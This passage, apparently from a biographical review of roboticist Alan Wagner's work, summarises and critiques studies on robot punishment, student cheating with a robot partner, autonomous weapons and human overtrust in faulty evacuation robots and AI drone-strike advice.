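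Chen and colleagues suggest that respondents were stricter about the pills because mistakes with them can be fatal. That is plausible, but the situations also differ in the person's age and the kind of deception, so the survey cannot isolate the effect of danger. The result still poses a problem for Wagner's earlier example of the patient with Alzheimer's disease, because respondents were more cautious about deception in a rather similar case.

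### Robots that punish

Wagner also studied whether people would accept punishment from a robot. *What Happens When Robots Punish?* (Jois and Wagner, 2021) gives the example of a library robot that shushes noisy visitors. Jois and Wagner expected people to prefer being punished by a robot because it would not be angry or judge them.

In their experiment, 40 people sorted colored chips while wearing a plywood exoskeleton that could lock their arms. Each container was labeled with the name of one color printed in another, and the rule for whether to follow the word or the ink kept changing. Participants could earn a $3 bonus by sorting 40 chips in two minutes. If they made a mistake or worked too slowly, a recorded voice told them they were being punished and had to stop for ten seconds. In one of the two rounds, the exoskeleton also locked their arms for those ten seconds.

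For half the participants, the robot delivered the punishments automatically. For the other half, the experimenter pressed a button when the software detected an error, and the recording was in the experimenter's voice. All participants knew in advance that they would be punished and by whom.

People with the robot punisher made more mistakes than those with the human, averaging 2.28 more in the round with spoken punishment and 1.67 more in the round that added the locked arms. They also complied less often, accepting every punishment in 21 of 40 rounds, compared with 30 of 40 under the human. Jois and Wagner suggest that people may not grant a robot the social authority to punish.

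The difference in mistakes may have another cause. Jois and Wagner counted mistakes by counting punishments. The robot automatically punished every error the software detected, but the experimenter had to notice an error and press a button, so any error the experimenter missed would have made the human-punished group look more accurate. Disobedience could also have added to the count, because people who kept sorting when they should have stopped had more chances to make mistakes. Among the 21 people who obeyed throughout, the difference was not statistically significant, although a real difference could easily go undetected in a group that small.

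The evidence on compliance is also tentative. Jois and Wagner had not expected anyone to disobey and had not planned to analyze disobedience. Their test treats the 80 rounds as independent, although each person contributed two, which makes the result (p = 0.036) look stronger than it is.

Unlike the staged fire, this experiment compared the robot with a human, and it suggests that any authority people grant a robot has limits. People may follow a robot that seems to be helping them but resist one that makes them lose time and money.

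In *Castigation by Robot*, a companion chapter on ethics, Jois and Wagner argue that authority often requires the power to punish, so robots in positions of authority must have that power too. This applies only if robots hold such positions, so someone who objects to robots punishing people could accept the premise and conclude that robots should not hold them.

### Robots and cheating students

Wagner received a one-year fellowship from Penn State's office for teaching technology to explore whether robots could encourage students to be honest. In Penn State's *Aerospace engineer to explore impact of social robots on students*, he described robots that would play Connect Four, Uno and checkers with students and give them "ethical nudges". For example, a robot might act sad after losing several games and give the student a chance to let it win, or it might pass up an opportunity to cheat.

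The experiment that followed measured something different. Ayub, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *If you Cheat, I Cheat*, tested whether students would cheat when they were working with a bad robot partner. They told 78 Penn State students that they would get extra course credit if they and a Baxter, a large two-armed robot, each sorted ten cards correctly in seven minutes. A hidden researcher controlled the robot and made it sort only eight or nine cards, some of them wrongly. Before taking a turn, each student watched another "participant", who was really working for the researchers. He either followed the rules or broke them, for instance by sorting cards on the robot's behalf. Half the students also had a written list of the rules in front of them. (Everyone received the credit in the end.)

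Of the 41 students who saw the other participant cheat, 36 cheated too, compared with seven of the 37 who saw no cheating. On average, students who had seen cheating broke the rules about 13 times, and the others about once. The written rules made no significant difference. Of the 43 students who cheated, 24 said afterwards that they had.

The effect is very large, but a change in honesty may not explain all of it. After the first turn, the researcher always congratulated the other participant on earning the credit. Students who had just watched that participant break the rules could have concluded that the researcher allowed it, which might also explain why so many did not think they had cheated. Seven students cheated without seeing anyone else do it, which contradicts Ayub and colleagues' statement that students cheat "only if they have witnessed a peer cheat".

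The study also can't show what difference the robot made, because no participant worked with a human partner. Ayub and colleagues chose a robot partly because they thought students would urge a slow human to do better. The robot gave no ethical nudges, so Wagner's original idea remained untested.

### Writing and teaching for a wider public

In February 2017 Wagner answered a reader of Penn State's *Ask an Ethicist* column who asked whether it is acceptable for a robot to kill in a war. He limited his answer to robots that decide for themselves which enemy to attack, when and how.

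He gives two arguments against such robots. A country that risks fewer of its own soldiers may go to war more readily, and robots were not yet as good as people at telling civilians from combatants. In their favor, leaders have a duty to reduce casualties once a war has begun, and sending robots may be one way to do it. Robots also feel no anger or stress, so they might commit fewer atrocities and follow the laws of war more reliably. This last argument also supports the ethical governor.

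Wagner takes neither side, but he predicts that human control will be hard to maintain. He writes that American military doctrine lets only a human decide to kill, but that a robot can act faster if it doesn't have to ask permission, and that military necessity could weaken the rule. He gives the example of the border between the two Koreas, where he says guns able to fire without human confirmation were already in place. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons was already looser than the doctrine he describes, since it required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

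He adds that countries usually make rules for a military technology only after they have used it, and that the effect of robots on war will probably stay unknown until the next major war. He sees this as a reason to debate the matter now. However, if speed erodes human control as he predicts, debate alone is unlikely to prevent it. He does not say whether he supports the ban that prompted the reader's question.

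In Penn State's *The advent of intelligent robots and their role in society*, Wagner described a new course for juniors and seniors from any field, planned for fall 2018. It would cover robots in the military, privacy, robots as sexual objects and the possibility of robots with wills of their own. He wanted students to form and defend their own positions, and said that lectures would not suit the subject "because there are no answers to these questions yet". He thought older ethics courses had mostly taught rules for particular situations, whereas robots were creating situations in which nobody knew the right thing to do.

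Wagner also co-wrote a textbook, *An Introduction to Ethics in Robotics and AI* (2021), with Christoph Bartneck, a researcher in human-robot interaction, and the philosophers Christoph Lütge and Sean Welsh. According to the Rock Ethics Institute, the book is meant to present balanced and sometimes conflicting views of the benefits and drawbacks of artificial intelligence.

Wagner's more recent public statements concern evacuation. In April 2025 he gave a seminar at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, which Robinette (2025) announced in *Evacuation Robotics*. Wagner argued that emergencies are a valuable setting for studying people and robots, but that researchers must pay close attention to people's emotions and to the ethics of what they build. He also offered a roadmap for developing and testing rescue robots. By then his experiments covered active shootings as well as fires. He has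 no known public statement from 2025 or 2026 on the risks of advanced AI in general.

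## Experiments on overtrust in robots and AI advice, 2016–2026

When Wagner moved to Penn State, he brought the Air Force grant for machines that calibrate a user's trust, and Howard stayed on as co-investigator. In Penn State's *Wagner receives funding to investigate overtrust with autonomous vehicles*, he gave the example of a system for landing military helicopters in deserts, where blown sand impairs the pilot's view. A pilot who trusts the system too much might stop monitoring the landing, or eventually lose the skill to land without the system.

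In 2018, Wagner and his student Nayyar proposed that a person overtrusts a robot by underestimating the harm that could come from following its recommendation, the probability that the recommendation is wrong, or both. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues adopted this definition in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (2023). It fits Wagner's earlier account of trust as a belief about risk. However, it complicates experiments, because a volunteer who correctly guesses that the fire is fake has not underestimated the harm, and so may not be overtrusting the robot by following it.

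In *Overtrust in the Robotic Age* (2018), Wagner, Borenstein and Howard brought concerns about overtrust to a wider audience of computer scientists. They discussed emergencies and self-driving cars, and worried that children, parents and other caregivers might overtrust healthcare robots.

One possible remedy is a robot that explains itself. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, tested explanations in a simulated building where a robot pointed one way and a crowd of animated people went another. Explanations made participants more likely to follow the robot, which helps when the robot has information the crowd lacks. To calibrate trust, however, an explanation should raise trust in a reliable robot and lower it in a faulty one.

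The same year, Wagner and Robinette wrote a chapter on explanations and trust, *An Explanation is not an Excuse*. As the title implies, a robot can explain its behavior without justifying it. In the apology study, for example, the robot made an unfounded statement about a closer exit.

### Evacuations in virtual reality

Wagner's main partner in the later experiments was Colin Holbrook, an associate professor of cognitive and information sciences at the University of California, Merced. Holbrook trained in evolutionary anthropology and in cultural and social psychology. According to UC Merced's *How I AI*, he turned to robots after attending research briefings funded by the Air Force. There he heard about plans for swarms of autonomous drones with a human operator "in the loop", which he thought would frighten anyone who knew psychology.

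Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022) explain in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* why the two groups moved their evacuation experiments into virtual reality. Fight-or-flight responses strongly affect the decisions of people who think they are in danger, so an experiment has to frighten its subjects a little. But a person who panics in a simulated fire could get hurt, and an ethics board has to approve the plan. Physical experiments are also slow and expensive, and the researchers wanted to vary many things, including the type of emergency and the robot's appearance.

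A participant first meets a physical robot in the laboratory. The robot is either RoboThespian, a life-sized humanoid with an expressive face, or a wheeled robot with arms, like the one in the staged fire. The participant then sits in a swivel chair and puts on a headset and shoe attachments that turn sliding feet into virtual steps. The headset shows a copy of the room, with the robot in the same place. A virtual elevator then takes the participant to a series of university buildings, supposedly to evaluate them.

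Nothing bad happens in the first building. The robot gives a tour, tells participants that they can go anywhere and leave by any exit, and then asks them to lead the way out.

The robot makes two obvious navigation errors in the second building before it finds the right room. The participant answers some survey questions there, and the emergency begins a few seconds later. In the shooting scenario, there are gunshots and screams, a bystander dies in view, and a window shatters. A large whiteboard in the room provides a good hiding place. The robot asks the participant to follow it and eventually heads for a distant exit near the shooter, ignoring closer exits that other people have just used to escape. In the fire scenario, smoke fills the building and bystanders collapse while the robot leads the participant away from marked exits. For a third group in the shooting scenario, the robot announces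 the emergency and then powers down, leaving participants without a guide.

This design addresses several doubts about the staged fire. Participants have practiced leaving on their own, so it is harder to argue that they thought they had to follow the robot. The group without a guide provides a baseline, and using two robots makes it possible to test whether appearance matters. Realism is still a problem, because participants know that a virtual gunman cannot hurt them, and they know when they consent that the program might include a life-threatening emergency. Holbrook and colleagues reported in 2023 that participants took the shooting seriously, and that they were adding full-body suits with 90 channels of electrical stimulation so that a simulated injury would cause real pain.

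The main measure is the extent to which people follow the robot's bad recommendations. The equipment also tracks where they look, whether they notice exit signs, and how close they stay to the robot, and it can record pupil size and grip strength as signs of stress. Holbrook and colleagues hoped to learn which of these measures predict overtrust. A robot meant to correct overtrust would need such warning signs, but it would have to detect them in a smoky corridor from someone not wearing a headset.

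Another Air Force grant supported this work, with additional money from the Army Research Office.

### Do people behave the same way in a headset?

According to Notre Dame's announcement of his talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Wagner concludes from simulations, virtual reality and physical experiments that people tend to overtrust robots. There is reason for caution about combining these results, because in his earlier experiments people followed an unreliable robot far more readily in a real hallway than on a screen.

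Physical experiments continued alongside the virtual ones. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues set off an unexpected smoke alarm during an experiment. A robot then offered to lead the participants to a distant, less familiar exit. The study had 112 participants, some alone and others in groups.

*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* compares an evacuation in virtual reality with the earlier physical experiment it replicated. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their plan in advance. In both versions, participants followed a robot to a room and read an article until a fire alarm sounded. The robot then tried to lead them to a distant exit, although closer, familiar ones were available. Participants' exit choices, evacuation times and trust in the robot closely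 matched across the two versions.

The study also used the virtual data to build a model of how evacuees move, which predicted their positions in the physical building with an average error of 0.42 centimeters. That is much shorter than a footstep, so the model was probably predicting each person's position a moment ahead, not a whole route.

The comparison is good evidence for virtual experiments in which people hear an alarm and choose an exit. It offers less support for the more violent scenarios, because nobody could ethically stage a physical shooting for comparison. It also might not reveal a bias that affects both settings equally, such as people following the robot to please the experimenters. Few other studies can help. Helgert, Straßmann and Eimler (2026), in *Extended Reality as a Research Instrument in Social Robotics*, searched for empirical studies from 2015 to 2025 that used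 virtual or augmented reality, and only 33 of 6,527 articles met their criteria.

### Advice about whether to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested whether people also defer to a machine that only offers an opinion, instead of asking them to follow it as an evacuation robot does. Holbrook designed the study and analyzed the data, and Wagner contributed to the writing. The Air Force grant that funded the virtual evacuations also funded this study.

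Participants controlled a simulated armed drone over 12 destinations. At each destination they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. They rated their confidence from 0 to 100, heard the robot's opinion, and answered again. The robot commented once more, and they either fired a missile or withdrew.

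The robot gave random opinions, disagreeing with the participant in half the trials whether or not the participant was right. When it introduced itself, it told participants that it could process such images but could make mistakes, and that the decisions were theirs. Nobody told participants during the task which answers were correct.

Beforehand, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction left by a drone strike. They also told participants that surviving enemies would kill civilians, so participants could not protect the innocent by never firing.

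The first experiment used 135 undergraduates. About half worked with RoboThespian in the room and half with a projection of it. The second used 423 Americans recruited online.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First judgments that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Judgments reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Judgments kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
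| Decisions to fire or withdraw that went against the first judgment, when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Judgments that were correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After a disagreement, the students were barely more accurate than a coin toss, and the online group was less accurate.

The reversal rates combine correct and incorrect first judgments. Separate rates can be estimated by assuming that first judgments were as accurate in the trials with disagreement as they were overall. On that assumption, the students gave up about 53 percent of their correct judgments and 72 percent of their wrong ones, while the online group gave up about 70 percent and 62 percent. The online estimates conflict with the paper's finding that people in both experiments gave up wrong judgments more readily, so the assumption probably fails for the second experiment, and the 70 percent is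 only a rough guide.

Participants who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident when the robot agreed and 8 to 10 points less confident when it disagreed. Those who reversed their answer had been less confident initially, averaging about 49 in the first experiment, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs.

The robot's body had little effect on how often people reversed their decisions. The students did so about as often for the projection as for the physical robot. In the second experiment, people reversed their decisions 67.9 percent of the time for an on-screen humanoid, 68.9 percent for a talking box with cameras, and 65.1 percent for the same box when it gave its opinions only as text.

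Holbrook and colleagues argue that participants deferred because they thought the robot was competent, not merely out of obedience. People who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed their decisions more often. However, they gave those ratings after the task, so some may have rated the robot highly because they had already gone along with it.

If participants did think the robot was competent, changing their minds was reasonable, because people should often defer to an adviser they believe is the better judge. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Their belief in the robot's competence was mistaken, but they had little chance to correct it without knowing any of the right answers. The robot did disagree with them half the time, which might have led them to suspect it was faulty.

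### What the drone study can say about real operators

Most of the participants were students or members of the public with no training in identifying targets. A drone crew has procedures, colleagues and experience of its equipment's mistakes, so these results might be a poor guide to how a crew would behave.

Holbrook and colleagues concede much of this, writing that the task "bears no resemblance to real-world military threat-detection procedures" and that later studies should include military, police or emergency medical personnel. They say they wanted a decision that felt grave and uncertain, not a model of a drone crew, and participants said they took it seriously. In UC Merced's *Study* (2024), Holbrook said that the design tested the broader problem of trusting AI too much under uncertainty. He thought the findings could apply to police officers deciding whether to shoot, paramedics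 deciding whom to treat first and, to some degree, people buying a home.

The reply is a sound defense of the experiment but doesn't support all of those applications. Police officers and paramedics are also trained professionals, so the original objection applies equally to them. The evidence that participants took the task seriously is also weaker for the online group, because the researchers excluded anyone who did not report doing so. The study does show that people readily accept a machine's advice when they doubt their own judgment and never learn whether the machine is right. Some military decisions also lack that feedback. Holbrook and colleagues point out that a military may count everyone killed in a strike as a combatant unless someone proves otherwise, in which case operators would seldom learn of their errors.

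They also consider the view that engineers should simply make the AI reliable. They accept this for narrow tasks at which machines clearly outperform people, but they doubt it for decisions that depend on understanding a whole situation, partly because human-labeled training data can carry human biases into the system.

For those cases they suggest making people deliberate before seeing the AI's advice, or giving advice only on request. Buçinca and colleagues had reduced overreliance with similar methods in a task about planning healthy meals. The drone experiment gives some reason to doubt the first suggestion. Participants took as long as they liked to give a first answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed.

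More encouragingly, people in both experiments were less willing to change their minds after judging that they were looking at civilians than after judging that they were looking at enemies. Holbrook and colleagues infer that people may resist bad advice to do harm more than bad advice to refrain from it.

### Following a robot toward danger

In December 2026, news outlets reported on a virtual evacuation study led by UC Merced and published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* reported that nearly three in five participants followed the robots into simulated danger. The scenario closely resembles one that Holbrook, Wagner and their colleagues described in 2023, but the coverage does not establish that Wagner was an author. Hong (2026), in *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* on the South Korean news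 site Insight, credits researchers at UC Merced without naming them.

According to Hong, about 300 university students took part. The virtual laboratory copied the real one down to a red stapler on a desk. In the fire scenario, a device worn around the neck gave off the smell of smoke and a heater blew warm air. In the shooting scenario, participants heard the researchers' own recordings of screams and breaking glass.

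Before the emergency began, the guide robot took two wrong turns and admitted its mistakes. It then told participants to follow it, and 59 percent went past a safe exit or hiding place toward the fire or gunfire. The figure was 69 percent for a humanoid robot and 49 percent for a less human-like one. When the robot shut down instead, every participant escaped or hid.

This last result provides a baseline that the staged fire lacked. Everyone without a guide found safety, so the difference was due to the robot's directions. The result doesn't rule out that participants followed the robot to comply with the experiment, because those whose robot had shut down had no instructions to obey. Participants who liked robots more were also more likely to follow, which suggests that their reasons were at least partly social.

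The 20-point gap between the robots is far larger than the differences in the drone study. Holbrook and colleagues had anticipated something like this in 2024. They suggested that a robot's appearance might matter little when it classifies images, since a box with cameras is suited to that job, and that people under stress might be especially prone to treat a machine as a teammate. The evacuation researchers similarly propose that extreme stress narrows people's attention and strengthens their urge to rely on others, and that this urge becomes dangerous when people mistake a fallible machine for a well-meaning companion.

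By contrast, in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) had 50 people talk and make joint decisions with Pepper, a commercial humanoid. When the robot made errors, people became more suspicious of it, especially when it was an expressive conversation partner. The two findings are compatible if suspicion formed in a calm conversation does not last into an emergency, or if people can distrust a robot and follow it anyway. Neither study tested these explanations, since one had no emergency and the other had no calm decision for comparison.

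In the UC Merced profile, Holbrook advises designers to avoid making robots too human-like in some settings. A less human-like guide would have sent fewer people toward the fire. But fewer people might also follow it when its directions are good, and the 2023 study could not test this because no group had a reliable guide.
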